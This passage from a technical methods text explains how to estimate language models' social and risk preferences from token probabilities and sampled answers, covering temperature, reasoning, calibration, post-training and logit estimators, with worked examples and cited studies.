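Since p is unknown at the start, Buchanan and Foster suggest sampling in two waves. The first covers a broad range of menus and gives rough estimates. The second puts most of the queries on menus where those estimates predict near-indifference, while keeping the menus varied enough to separate the parameters. In their own experiment, they used equal repetitions so that results would be comparable across models. The two-wave design seems better for studying a single model closely, although position bias also has the most influence on near-indifferent menus.

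### Where counting fails

When a model gives one option a very high probability, a small sample usually contains no other answer. The table shows how likely this is, assuming independent one-letter answers sampled at temperature 1.

| Log-odds gap | Probability of the less likely option | Chance that 20 answers are identical | Average draws until the less likely option appears | Draws for a standard error of 0.5 |
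|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 0.2% | 4 | 20 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 8% | 8 | 38 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 70% | 56 | 226 |
| 6 | 0.25% | 95% | 404 | 1,622 |
| 8 | 0.03% | 99% | 2,982 | about 12,000 |

The true gap on Menu 2 in the running example is only 4, yet the researcher would see twenty Share answers in a row 70 percent of the time. The observed log-odds would then be infinite. The same difficulty, called separation, can affect a model fitted to many menus at once. Twenty identical answers still set a lower limit on the gap. At 95 percent confidence, the less likely option has a probability below about 14 percent, so the gap is at least 1.8. But the researcher can't tell from these answers whether the gap is 3, 6 or 20.

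Gaps of this size are common in the portfolio experiments. After correcting for position, Buchanan and Foster found that the log-odds gaps of their open-weight models averaged 4.2 in absolute size on menus that traded higher return against higher risk, and 6.1 on menus where one portfolio was better on both counts. Gaps between divisions of money may be larger or smaller, but the same problem occurs in the dictator game. Wang, Yao and colleagues collected 100 answers from GPT-4o, and it gave away exactly 50 dollars every time. We can conclude from this, at 95 percent confidence, only that the other offers together have a probability below about 3 percent, so the model could favour an even split by 35 to 1 or by a million to 1.

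Raising the temperature makes minority answers more frequent, which in principle makes the gap easier to estimate when the answer is one letter. At a temperature of 3, a gap of 6 becomes a gap of 2, which the researcher can estimate from a few dozen answers and multiply by 3. This also multiplies the sampling error by 3, but about 340 draws would still give a standard error of 0.5 on the original scale, compared with 1,622 draws at temperature 1. However, a high temperature also makes every irrelevant token more likely, so a larger share of the replies may be unreadable. Changing the menu is usually better, because making Share more expensive brings the model closer to indifference and the new menu also helps to estimate κ.

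### When the model reasons first

With a one-token answer, counting at temperature 1 estimates the token probability itself. If the model reasons before answering, the choice probability becomes an average over all the texts it might write:

P(choice) = Σ_r P(r) × P(choice | r)

Here r is one complete reasoning text, P(r) is the probability that the model writes it, and P(choice | r) is the probability of the choice once that text is in the context. There are far too many possible texts to compute the sum directly, so a researcher can only sample texts and see which choices follow.

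As a simplified example, suppose a model facing Menu 1 writes one of two texts before choosing. With probability 0.7 it writes about fairness, and then shares with probability 0.99. With probability 0.3 it writes about maximising its own payoff, and then shares with probability 0.05. The overall probability of Share is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.05, or about 0.71.

A researcher who let this model reason once and then read the probability of the answer letter would find either 0.99 or 0.05. Each value is exact for that reasoning text, but neither is close to the overall probability of 0.71. Sampling the letter twenty times after the same text would only estimate the same 0.99 or 0.05. Estimating the overall probability requires new reasoning for each of the twenty answers, and the n in the error formula is the number of reasoning texts.

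Averaging the log-odds over texts also gives the wrong result. The log-odds of Share are 4.6 after the fairness text and −2.9 after the other one, and their weighted average is 2.3, which corresponds to a probability of 0.91. The researcher has to average the probabilities first and then convert the result to log-odds, which gives log-odds of 0.89.

With an open-weight model, one can record the probability of the answer letter after each sampled piece of reasoning, instead of drawing a letter, and average these probabilities. This removes the randomness of the last token, but in the example it lowers the variance of the estimate by only about a tenth, because the reasoning has nearly determined the choice before the model gives the letter. Token probabilities therefore lose most of their advantage in precision when the model reasons before answering.

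Written reasoning also changes the effect of temperature. With a one-letter answer, temperature rescales the log-odds and can never change which option is more likely. When the model reasons first, temperature acts on every word of the text, and the majority choice can flip. Suppose the first word of the reasoning determines the choice. At temperature 1, one opening word has probability 0.4 and leads to Keep, while two others have probability 0.3 each and lead to Share, so the model shares 60 percent of the time. At 0.25, the most likely opening word becomes more likely, and the model keeps 61 percent of the time. As the temperature approaches zero, it always keeps. The researcher therefore can't recover the result at temperature 1 by rescaling the log-odds.

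Written reasoning weakens the link between sampling and the random-utility model. Buchanan and Foster's proof that the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution applies to the draw of a single token. Sampling a line of argument adds further randomness, which need not follow that distribution. A researcher can still fit a logit model to reasoned choices, but its formula is then an assumption to test against the data, as it is for human subjects.

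### Reasoning and risk aversion in four models

Buchanan and Foster repeated their portfolio experiment on four small open-weight models, this time telling the models to explain their reasoning before giving a final choice. In their utility function, a portfolio's value is its expected return minus a risk-aversion coefficient times the sum of its variance and its squared expected return. The table compares the estimates of this coefficient and of the scale κ.

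| Model | κ without reasoning | κ with reasoning | Risk aversion without reasoning | Risk aversion with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.039 | 0.182 | 0.0091 | 0.0050 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.237 | 0.0114 | 0.0065 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.249 | 0.260 | 0.0079 | 0.0097 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.311 | 0.608 | 0.0031 | 0.0039 |

The scale rose in all four models, so their choices responded more sharply to differences in fitted utility. Risk aversion fell by more than 40 percent in Llama and Ministral and rose by about a quarter in Gemma and Qwen. These changes are economically large. For a portfolio with an expected return of 10 percent and a standard deviation of 30 percent, Llama's risk penalty fell from 9.1 to 5.0 percentage points.

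Buchanan and Foster give no standard errors for the estimates with reasoning, and they don't state how many reasoning texts they sampled for each menu. The number of texts matters especially for κ, because the log-odds after a single text tend to be extreme, as in the example above. Using one text per menu could therefore give a higher estimate of κ even if the model's overall choice probabilities were no more extreme.

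Their tests of different prompt wordings show how much the estimates can change without any reasoning. A compact version of the prompt lowered Llama's risk aversion from 0.0091 to 0.0002, and two rewordings each lowered Ministral's from 0.0114 to 0.0043. In three of the four models (all but Qwen), at least one rewording changed risk aversion more than reasoning did. Rewording is a less likely explanation for the increases in κ, which in Llama, Ministral and Qwen were far larger than any increase from rewording. Gemma's increase was too small to mean much. So there is reasonable evidence that reasoning made most of these models more decisive on this task, but only weak evidence that it systematically changed their attitude to risk.

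All of this concerns risk, and a weight on others' payoffs could respond differently, but the distinction between scale and preference still applies. If a model shares more often after reasoning, its weight on others' payoffs may have risen, or its choices may just follow the same weight more closely.

### Direct and reasoned choices between lives

A study of a larger and more recent model found a small gain in consistency and a substantial change in trade-offs. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) showed OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans the same pairs of life stories and asked which life they would prefer. The stories differed in income, age at death, hardship at work and other features. They prompted the model to choose as an American adult would, so the results describe its picture of human preferences more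 than its own default preferences.

The model answered in two ways. For direct choices, its output was limited to a single token, A or B. For reasoned choices, it reasoned at a medium setting before giving its final answer. In both cases, the temperature was the default of 1 and each query was independent.

Buchanan and Foster asked about a few hundred menus twenty times each, whereas Abdel Haq and colleagues collected nearly 30,000 choices over more than 20,000 distinct scenarios and repeated only 2,051 of them to measure noise. This design can't reveal the choice probability on any particular menu, but a regression can still estimate weights that are common to all menus.

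On the repeated scenarios, the correlation between the model's first and second answers was 0.83 without written reasoning and 0.88 with it. Since the two options were chosen about equally often, the model picked the same story about 92 percent of the time without reasoning and 94 percent with it. People who saw the same pair again four weeks later picked the same story 74 percent of the time.

Abdel Haq and colleagues converted these correlations into noise rates by assuming that the chooser has a fixed preference in each scenario and answers at random some fraction of the time. Two answers then have a correlation of (1 − noise rate)², which implies noise rates of 8.8 percent for direct choices and 6.4 percent for reasoned ones. For a model that answers with one sampled token, a constant noise rate can only be an average across scenarios, because the softmax produces many reversals near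 indifference and almost none when the model strongly prefers one option. Still, the lower noise rate with reasoning is consistent with the higher scale in Buchanan and Foster's models.

The valuations are a closer parallel to the payoff weight. Abdel Haq and colleagues divided the effect of each feature on the choice by the effect of income, and in such a ratio the scale cancels out. Relative to the human valuations, their regression results imply the following:

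| Feature, valued in terms of income | GPT-5.4, direct choice | GPT-5.4, reasoned choice |
|---|---|---|
| Longer life | 1.4 times the human value | 2.3 times the human value |
| Hardship at work | 0.7 times the human value | 1.8 times the human value |

With reasoning, the model gave less weight to income and more to the other two features. If reasoning had only reduced the noise, these ratios would have stayed roughly the same. Abdel Haq and colleagues could not reject equality between the direct valuations and the human ones, but for reasoned choices they could reject it for longevity. They tested each mode against people but did not test the two modes against each other, so the difference between the two columns is only suggestive.

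Even so, reasoned choices were slightly better at predicting which story an individual person would pick, with a correlation of 0.36 compared with 0.33. So a method can match more choices and still get the trade-offs between features wrong. Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest, as one interpretation, that reasoning helps the model notice the most salient parts of a story, while trade-offs between income and years of life depend more on intuition. Their experiment wasn't designed to test this. The stories also don't involve a partner whose payoff is at stake, so a researcher studying social preferences would have to run the same comparison on menus of money.

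### Setting the temperature on reasoning models

Users often can't choose the temperature with OpenAI's reasoning models. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on the company's developer forum, a user posted the error message they got after requesting a temperature of 0.1 from GPT-5 nano. According to the message, the model supports only the default value of 1. A table that users compiled in another thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, shows the same restriction for reasoning models in general. It lists GPT-5.2 as an exception, because that model accepts temperature and top-p when its reasoning effort (how much it thinks before answering) is set to "none".

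Access to token scores follows a similar pattern. Log-probabilities are not supported with reasoning models, according to an error message in a third thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, although one user still obtained some from GPT-5.1. User posts are weaker evidence than official documentation, and the rules can change with each release, but the error messages come from OpenAI's own servers.

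OpenAI's reasoning guide lists effort levels from "none" to "max", though the supported levels depend on the model. According to OpenAI's model guide, GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the company's current models, supports "low" to "max", with "medium" as the default, but not "none" or "minimal". If GPT-6.1 Sol follows the same rule as the GPT-5 reasoning models, its temperature is also fixed. Other providers may set different rules.

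A temperature fixed at 1 is mostly harmless, since researchers would choose that value anyway. But it prevents them from repeating the estimation at other temperatures to confirm that the preference stays the same, a check that Buchanan and Foster recommend for sampled choices. The reasoning effort matters more because it changes which texts the model is likely to write, which can change the choice probabilities. A study should report it alongside the model version. Because GPT-6.1 Sol has no "none" setting, researchers also can't switch off its reasoning to repeat the direct-choice half of the life-stories experiment.

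## Whether token probabilities match sampled frequencies

When a model gives a one-token answer at temperature 1 without truncation, the frequency of an answer across repeated samples estimates its token probability, so the two can differ only by sampling error. Many papers describe token probabilities as badly calibrated, but they usually compare the probabilities with something other than the model's own answers.

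### Three meanings of calibration

To estimate a model's payoff weight, a researcher needs token probabilities that match how often the model gives each answer, because the weight describes the model's choices. A researcher who uses the model as a stand-in for human subjects needs probabilities that match the share of people who choose each option. The same probabilities can meet one requirement but not the other. If the model shares on Menu 1 73 percent of the time and only 40 percent of people do, a token probability of 0.73 for sharing matches the model's behavior but overstates how often people share.

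In machine learning, calibration usually refers to how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. Researchers group the answers by confidence, take the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average these differences, weighted by group size. This measure does not directly apply to a money menu, because neither Keep nor Share is correct. A researcher could ask the model to predict what a particular person chose, which does have a correct answer, but that would test the model's knowledge of people.

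### Why scores and counts can differ

Sampling settings, which are easy to overlook, can make sampled frequencies differ from token probabilities. At a temperature of 0.6, the default that Wang, Yao and colleagues used for Llama, a log-odds gap of 1 becomes 1/0.6, or 1.67, and the probability of Share on Menu 1 rises from 0.73 to 0.84. The sampled counts would then include about eleven more Share answers per hundred than the original scores imply. Top-p truncation distorts the counts more on one-sided menus, where it can remove the minority answer altogether.

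Leaving out some of the tokens that spell a label has a similar effect, because the sampler still draws them. In the earlier example, "A" had logits of 20 with a leading space and 17 without, and "B" had 20.4 and 20.3. Someone who reads only the versions with a space will expect B 60 percent of the time, but sampling will produce it 73 percent of the time.

When several tokens count as the same label, temperature also no longer divides the gap between labels exactly. At a temperature of 0.6, the same four logits give a gap of 1.27, whereas dividing the original gap by 0.6 gives 1.66. The difference arises because a low temperature favours a single strong token over several that share the probability, and "B" is split between two nearly equal tokens. Multiplying the sampled log-odds by the temperature would therefore recover a gap of 0.76 instead of 1. A researcher who can see the token scores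 can avoid this error by applying the temperature to each token before adding up the probabilities for each label.

An API that returns only the most likely tokens may hide some of these versions of a label. A missing option can be no more likely than the least likely token returned, and its probability can't exceed the total that the returned tokens leave over. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), an early study of survey answers, used both limits for missing options. The second limit also applies to the combined probability of all the missing versions of a label.

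Rounding is a subtler problem. Many researchers run models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that can represent only multiples of 0.125 between 16 and 32. If the software stores logits in this format, a gap between two logits near 20 can be off by up to 0.125. On Menu 1 with κ = 1, that moves the payoff weight by at most 0.016. But with κ = 0.1 and a weight of 0.5, the gap itself is 0.1, which is smaller than the spacing between representable values. Buchanan and Foster ran into this problem when they fine-tuned a model with small logit gaps, and they had to choose a larger scale so that rounding errors wouldn't obscure the preference signal.

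Scores and counts differ when they come from different versions of the model, for instance when a researcher samples from a hosted model and reads the scores from a compressed copy. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) finds that compressing a model by rounding or removing parameters changes some of its top choices. Adjusting the temperature can't reverse these changes. Rounding the logits doesn't by itself make scores and counts differ, because a sampler that uses the rounded logits has the same error.

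Hosted models may also vary from call to call. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) warns that even a temperature of 0 does not guarantee identical output. *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions* (2024) reports that the returned log-probabilities changed between calls, so its method averages the probabilities over repeated calls. Averaging probabilities rather than log-probabilities is correct because the server draws each answer from the probabilities of that particular call, so an answer's long-run frequency equals its mean probability. The same is true when a model writes different reasoning each time.

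A researcher can test for all of these problems at once by sampling answers on menus with a wide range of token gaps and fitting a logit regression of the sampled choices on those gaps. If the token probabilities match the sampled frequencies, the slope is 1 and the intercept is 0. A slope of 1.67 would suggest a hidden temperature of 0.6, and an intercept far from zero could mean that a label token is missing. The test needs many answers in total. On Menu 1, the standard error of the observed proportion is 0.10 with 20 answers, nearly as large as the difference between 0.73 and 0.84, and 0.02 with 400 answers.

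### The comparison on fables

Published tests of this kind seem rare, perhaps because the result follows from how the sampler works. Marcuzzo and colleagues did a similar but small experiment on 100 of their fables, each with five possible morals. They ran two models three times at temperature 1. For each run, they scored both the first token the model generated and the option with the highest token probability.

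| Model | Accuracy of the generated token | Accuracy of the most probable option |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70.0% (± 0.6) | 71.0% (± 1.1) |
| GPT-4o | 83.0% (± 1.7) | 81.5% (± 2.1) |

The ranges, which are standard deviations across runs, overlap for both models, and Marcuzzo and colleagues concluded that either method is valid. Their conclusion is reasonable for scoring a benchmark, but the overlap doesn't establish that the probabilities match the sampled frequencies. If a model gave the correct moral a probability of 0.6 for every fable, the most probable option would be right every time, but the sampled answer would be right only 60 percent of the time, even with a perfectly working sampler. The similar accuracies in the table therefore suggest mainly that both models put most of their probability on one moral for most fables. Their answers would be much the same at a temperature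 of 0.6, so the experiment could not have detected a wrong temperature setting.

Researchers could repeat this experiment with proper counts on some hosted models. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) obtained token probabilities for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash through APIs, so Buchanan and Foster's statement that OpenAI's API exposes no log-probabilities was probably too broad.

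### Confidence on exam questions

Most of the alarming numbers concern the third meaning of calibration, how well confidence matches correctness. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested small open-weight models under five prompt wordings on each of five datasets, with 500 questions per combination. For five main models, it computed the calibration error of the first-token probabilities twice, once from the raw probability of the chosen label and once after renormalising over the valid labels.

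The errors with raw and renormalised probabilities differed by 0.149 on average, and by more than 0.20 in about a quarter of the combinations. In the most extreme case, Mistral 7B had an error of 0.891 with raw probabilities and 0.066 with renormalised ones. The model had put most of its probability on tokens that were not labels, so the raw error mostly measured formatting. If a paper reports poor calibration without specifying which probabilities it used, formatting could be the cause there too.

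The choice of token to read had an even larger effect. When Karmakar and Chatterjee asked the models to reason first but still scored the first character of the reply, accuracy on a set of science questions fell from about 80 to 14 percent. Searching the same replies for the final answer restored nearly all of the lost accuracy.

They also asked each model to state its confidence as a number. The table shows the results for MMLU-Pro, a hard set of exam questions with ten options each.

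| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error, token probability | Calibration error, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 15.7% | 0.497 | 0.783 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.9% | 0.315 | 0.673 |
| Phi-4-mini | 29.4% | 0.192 | 0.608 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.7% | 0.085 | 0.625 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.5% | 0.125 | 0.707 |

Stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than accuracy. On the four easier datasets, neither kind of confidence was consistently better calibrated than the other, so the overconfidence depends on the task. Some models also failed to give a readable number. With one wording, Mistral gave one in only 0.2 percent of its replies on a sentiment task.

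These results don't show whether a model's payoff weight is right, but the comparison of stated confidence with token probability carries over to preferences because it needs no correct answer. On MMLU-Pro, stated confidence was also 25 to 60 percentage points higher than the token probability of the same answer. Suppose a model shares on Menu 1 with probability 0.73, but its stated confidence in that choice is 95 percent. Treating 0.95 as the choice probability would give a log-odds gap of 2.94 and, at κ = 1, a payoff weight of 0.74 instead of 0.50.

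### Asking the model for the whole distribution

Researchers who simulate people with language models often ask the model to state a percentage for each option. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto compared this method with two others: reading token probabilities and having the model write 30 answers in one reply. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) reports that, in their results, the stated percentages came closest to human opinion. The 30 answers in one reply are not independent, so they are a poor substitute for answers from 30 separate conversations.

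Liu, Kaneko and Chu examined why stated percentages do so well. They asked models to answer survey questions as members of particular groups and measured how spread out the answers were, on a scale where 0 means that one option has all the probability and 1 means that all options are equally likely. Across six models, the spread averaged 0.32 for token probabilities and 0.85 for stated percentages, compared with 0.75 for people. On the World Values Survey, the most likely answer was about equally close to the human one under both methods, so the advantage of stated percentages came almost entirely from their spread.

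A flat distribution can match a population's opinions by coincidence. When Liu and colleagues ranked 66 countries and regions by how closely their opinions matched the percentages stated by OLMo 3.1 32B, Mongolia came second, although the model's training data contained almost no Mongolian text. Opinion in Mongolia is divided nearly evenly among the options, so almost any flat distribution would match it.

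Stated percentages and token probabilities often favour different answers, which is the more serious problem for estimating preferences. Their most likely answers differed on 37 percent of the World Values Survey questions, averaged over three models. Liu and colleagues propose a weighted mixture of the two distributions, fitted so that its top answer usually matches that of the token probabilities. The mixture matched 95.6 percent of the time, compared with 71.6 percent for the stated percentages, and was only slightly further from human opinion than the stated percentages were. It may well be useful for simulating surveys, but a payoff weight estimated from it would describe neither the model's own choices nor its predictions about people.

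The same divergence appears when researchers sample answers instead of reading scores. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), models either named one travel destination at a time or stated probabilities for a whole set. The stated probabilities covered 34 or 35 destinations and were about as spread out as a uniform distribution over 16 to 19. The single choices fell on very few destinations, even at temperature 1. The paper interprets these choices as a point estimate and the stated probabilities as the model's beliefs. For a study of preferences, though, the frequencies at temperature 1 are the choice probabilities, however one-sided they are.

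*BehaviorBench* (2026) is more relevant to social preferences because its tasks include behaviour in games. Most general-purpose models matched the human distribution more closely when they stated a distribution than when they gave individual answers. Models trained on behavioural data tended to show the reverse. One of them, Centaur 70B, ranked second on individual answers and last on stated distributions.

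A model's sampled answers may not match a distribution even when the prompt states it. *Sample What You Say* (2026) gave models the target probability of each option to three decimals and drew 250 answers per prompt. It measured the gap by total variation, which for a two-option menu is the difference between the target and actual probability of either option. On global opinion questions, the median excess over the expected distance was 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 0.10 for Llama 3.1 8B. Special training reduced the excess to 0.03. Larger models may do better than these small ones, but a model's statement that it would share 73 percent of the time needs checking against its answers.

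Raising the temperature is another way to make simulated answers as varied as human ones. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that higher temperatures largely prevented survey answers from collapsing onto one option, but also produced more invalid replies. Phi-3's answers still varied too little when it answered in the role of a survey respondent. Temperature also cannot change which one-letter answer is more likely, so if most people keep on Menu 1 and the model usually shares, no temperature will make its answers favour Keep.

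### How post-training can sharpen choices

Token probabilities may be so concentrated partly because of post-training, the stage in which developers turn a model that predicts text into an assistant. In a common form of it, the model earns a reward for good answers and pays a penalty for moving away from its original probabilities. If λ (lambda) is the strength of the penalty, the best possible result of this training is

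log-odds after = log-odds before + (reward for Share − reward for Keep) / λ

Real training only approximates this formula, but the formula shows how choices become more extreme. When λ is small, even a slight difference in reward adds a lot to the gap.

What happens to the payoff weight depends on what the reward favours. Suppose the reward difference, after division by λ, is itself a scale times a utility gap, with its own payoff weight. Since the utility gap is linear in the weight, the two parts combine as follows:

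κ after = κ before + κ of the reward

w after = (κ before × w before + κ of the reward × w of the reward) / κ after

For example, if a model starts with κ = 0.1 and w = 0.5, adding a reward with κ = 0.9 and the same weight changes only the scale. The probability of Share rises from 0.52 to 0.73 on Menu 1 and from 0.60 to 0.98 on Menu 2. If the reward's weight is 0.3 instead, the model's weight falls to 0.32, and it now usually keeps rather than shares on Menu 1. A model with weak initial preferences therefore ends up with a weight close to that of its reward.

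The evidence that ordinary post-training has this effect is indirect. The open-weight models that Liu and colleagues tested had all been post-trained, so the results can't show how much of the concentration in their probabilities was there before. Buchanan and Foster's experiment shows only that deliberate training can change the scale. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B towards two chosen levels of risk aversion, and κ rose from 0.039 to 1.001 in one version and to 0.719 in the other. Risk aversion also changed, as intended.

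Buchanan and Foster also trained three versions with the same target for risk aversion but target scales of 1, 2 and 4. The models reached these scales almost exactly. To test whether anything else had changed, they added a third portfolio that was worse than both others and measured how far the log-odds between the original two moved. On their index, where 1 means no movement, the three versions scored 0.948, 0.857 and 0.496.

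A larger scale magnifies any such movement, so the score had to fall somewhat. By a rough calculation from the index formula, multiplying the first model's logits by 2 would have lowered its score only to about 0.90, and multiplying them by 4 only to about 0.80. Training for a larger scale seems to have changed the pattern of choices too. The comparison of the three versions leaves out their estimated risk aversion, so it doesn't show whether the preference itself stayed the same.

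### When rescaling changes the payoff weight

Multiplying every log-odds gap by the same number leaves the estimated payoff weight unchanged, as long as the researcher also estimates κ. The weight depends on the ratio between gaps, so the common factor cancels. At a temperature of 0.6, the gaps of 1 and 4 on the two menus become 1.67 and 6.67, which still imply a weight of 0.5 but a scale of 1.67. A researcher who fixed κ at 1 would get a weight of 0.58 from Menu 1 and 0.67 from Menu 2.

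Other changes affect the two menus unequally. The same model starts with w = 0.5 and κ = 1, and the table shows the values of w and κ that would fit its choices exactly after each change.

| Change | Gap on Menu 1 | Gap on Menu 2 | Fitted κ | Fitted w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Temperature of 0.6 | 1.67 | 6.67 | 1.67 | 0.50 |
| Fixed bonus of 1 for any even split | 2 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
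| One answer in ten is random | 0.89 | 2.65 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| Gap on Menu 2 doubles | 1 | 8 | 3 | 0.42 |
| Top-p of 0.9 | 1 | infinite | none | none |

The doubled gap could arise if post-training made the model especially averse to leaving somebody with nothing, as Keep does on Menu 2. The model would then share more often, yet its fitted payoff weight would fall from 0.50 to 0.42. In the formula, only a larger scale can produce a steep rise in the gap from one menu to the other, and with a larger scale the weight must be lower to keep the gap on Menu 1 at 1.

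With two menus and two unknowns, the fit is perfect in every row that has one, so the researcher can't tell from the fit whether the model's choices have stopped following a single payoff weight. A third menu can reveal the problem. But a menu where Keep gives 12 and 4 and Share gives 9 each would add no information about the formula's shape, because the utility gap is again 8w − 3.

A menu with Keep at (14, 2) and Share at (9, 9) is more useful, because its utility gap is 12w − 5. Neither option leaves anyone with nothing, so in the doubled-gap case the model's own gap would still be 1 and it would share 73 percent of the time. The fitted values predict a gap of 0 and a sharing probability of 0.50. A few dozen sampled answers, or one forward pass, would reveal the error.

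## Fitting a random-utility model to each kind of data

Some combination of payoff weight and scale usually fits the choices from two menus exactly. With three or more menus, there is usually no exact fit, so the researcher needs a rule for finding the best fit. The random-utility model is the same for both kinds of data, but the researcher fits it to token scores with a linear regression and to sampled answers with a logit regression.

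### Softmax sampling as a random-utility model

Buchanan and Foster prove that drawing a token by softmax gives the same probabilities as adding τ times an independent Gumbel shock to every logit and taking the token with the highest total. In outline, the proof runs as follows:

1. Token i wins if u_i + τε_i is higher than u_j + τε_j for every other token j. This means that every rival shock ε_j must be smaller than ε_i + (u_i − u_j)/τ.
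2. A Gumbel shock is smaller than x with probability exp(−exp(−x)). For a given ε_i, this formula gives the chance that one particular rival loses.
3. The shocks are independent, so the chances for all the rivals multiply. A product of exponentials is the exponential of a sum, which leaves a single term containing Σ exp((u_j − u_i)/τ).
4. Averaging over all possible values of ε_i gives 1/K, where K = Σ_j exp((u_j − u_i)/τ) and the sum now includes token i itself.

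Multiplying the top and bottom of 1/K by exp(u_i/τ) turns it into the softmax formula. For logits of 1 and 0 at τ = 1, K is 1 + exp(−1), or 1.37, so the first token has a probability of 0.73, as before. This holds even if the software draws no Gumbel shocks, because only the probabilities have to match.

With human subjects, researchers have to guess the distribution of the shocks. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) notes that Gumbel shocks lead to a logistic choice rule, while normally distributed shocks lead to the Thurstone–Mosteller model. When a language model answers with one sampled token, the sampling procedure makes the choice rule logistic.

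### A stable payoff weight is a further assumption

The proof works for any logits. A model that always gives "A" a logit 1 higher than "B", whatever the letters stand for, is also a random-utility model, but it has no preference about money. The equivalence therefore does not show whether the logits follow a utility function over payoffs.

Buchanan and Foster assume that each logit equals κ times the option's utility plus a constant that is the same for all options in the prompt and so cancels from every comparison. For payoffs, this means assuming that utility is linear in both payoffs and that the weight w and the scale κ are the same on every menu. Any of these conditions can fail, and checking them requires data from many menus.

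There is evidence that the payoff weight shifts a lot between tasks. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, gave three open-weight models fifteen one-shot choice tests and three repeated games with a scripted partner. They fitted a utility function with terms for both players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. Without instructions about what to value, the models weighted their own and the partner's payoff about equally in the tests, but put almost no weight on the partner's payoff in the games. Estimates from repeated games depend on assumptions about how far ahead a player plans. But even in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan for, the models earned more for themselves than the tests predicted. So a weight estimated from choice tests may be a poor predictor of how the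 same model plays a game.

### The estimator for token scores

For each menu j, the researcher calculates how much the chooser's and the partner's payoffs change between Keep and Share, and regresses the log-odds gap on these two differences:

gap_j = α + θ₁ × (own payoff difference)_j + θ₂ × (partner's payoff difference)_j + η_j

The constant α absorbs a fixed preference for one letter, which researchers can also remove by showing each menu a second time with the labels swapped. The error η_j is whatever the payoffs fail to explain. Under the single-weight utility, the slopes are

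θ₁ = κ(1 − w) and θ₂ = κw

Adding them gives κ, and dividing the second by the sum gives the payoff weight:

κ = θ₁ + θ₂ and w = θ₂ / (θ₁ + θ₂)

Sharing costs the chooser 3 and gives the partner 5 on Menu 1, and costs 4 and gives 12 on Menu 2. If the log-odds gaps are 1 and 4 and α is zero, both slopes must be 0.5, so κ = 1 and w = 0.5.

The regression can separate the two slopes only if the price of giving varies between menus. In the dictator game it doesn't, because every dollar for the partner costs the chooser one dollar. The gap is then κ(2w − 1) times the amount transferred, so the regression can estimate only the product κ(2w − 1). A model with w = 0.6 and κ = 0.5 would make the same choices on every such menu as a model with w = 1 and κ = 0.1.

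Menus where both parties gain from the same option help estimate the scale κ. If the options are 6 dollars each or 7 dollars each, the utility gap is 1 at any payoff weight, so the log-odds gap equals κ. Once a few such menus have fixed κ, the other menus can determine the weight.

Buchanan and Foster chose their portfolio menus with an algorithm. They combined 17 expected returns with 10 levels of risk, which gave 170 portfolios and 14,365 possible pairs. They excluded pairs in which one portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk, then added pairs one at a time, choosing the one that most improved the joint precision of the two slopes. This procedure, called D-optimal design, tends to select menus with large differences in both attributes and little correlation between those differences. It would work equally well for choosing menus of payoffs.

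### The estimator for sampled answers

With sampled answers, the researcher fits a binary logit to the counts. If Y_j of the n_j valid answers on menu j are Share, the model's probability of Share is

p_j = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + γ₁ × own payoff difference + γ₂ × partner's payoff difference)))

Maximum likelihood finds the values of a, γ₁ and γ₂ that make the observed counts most probable, by maximising

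Σ_j [Y_j log p_j + (n_j − Y_j) log(1 − p_j)]

The slopes are the earlier ones divided by the temperature, so γ₁ = κ(1 − w)/τ and γ₂ = κw/τ. The temperature cancels in the payoff weight, w = γ₂ / (γ₁ + γ₂), but not in the scale, κ = τ(γ₁ + γ₂). A researcher who doesn't know the temperature can still estimate w from one-letter answers but cannot tell a large κ from a low τ.

Sampled answers usually estimate w much more precisely than κ. Suppose we sample twenty answers on each of Menus 1, 2 and 3, where Menu 3 is the menu from the end of the previous section, with Keep at (14, 2) and Share at (9, 9). If w = 0.5, κ = 1 and there is no letter preference to estimate, the standard error is about 0.08 for w and 0.67 for κ. Sixty answers therefore estimate the weight reasonably well but the scale very poorly. Token probabilities from three forward passes would give both exactly, provided the utility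 formula is right.

These figures come from the delta method, which approximates the standard error of a ratio from the errors of its parts. In either regression (at τ = 1 for sampled answers), the result for the payoff weight is

standard error of w ≈ √(w² Var(θ₁) + (1 − w)² Var(θ₂) − 2w(1 − w) Cov(θ₁, θ₂)) / κ

Because κ is in the denominator, the weight is poorly determined for a model whose choices barely respond to payoffs. When κ is close to 0, the approximation fails and the ratio can take any value.

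In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between hotel rooms costing 1,600 to 3,200 Hong Kong dollars a night. They calculated willingness to pay for each feature by dividing its slope by the slope on price. Gemini 3.1 Pro's willingness to pay for access to the hotel club was 849 dollars when the prompt gave no information about the guest, and 92,562 dollars when it described a business traveller whose company paid for everything. The second figure is most likely so large because price barely affected the choices, which made the denominator close to zero.

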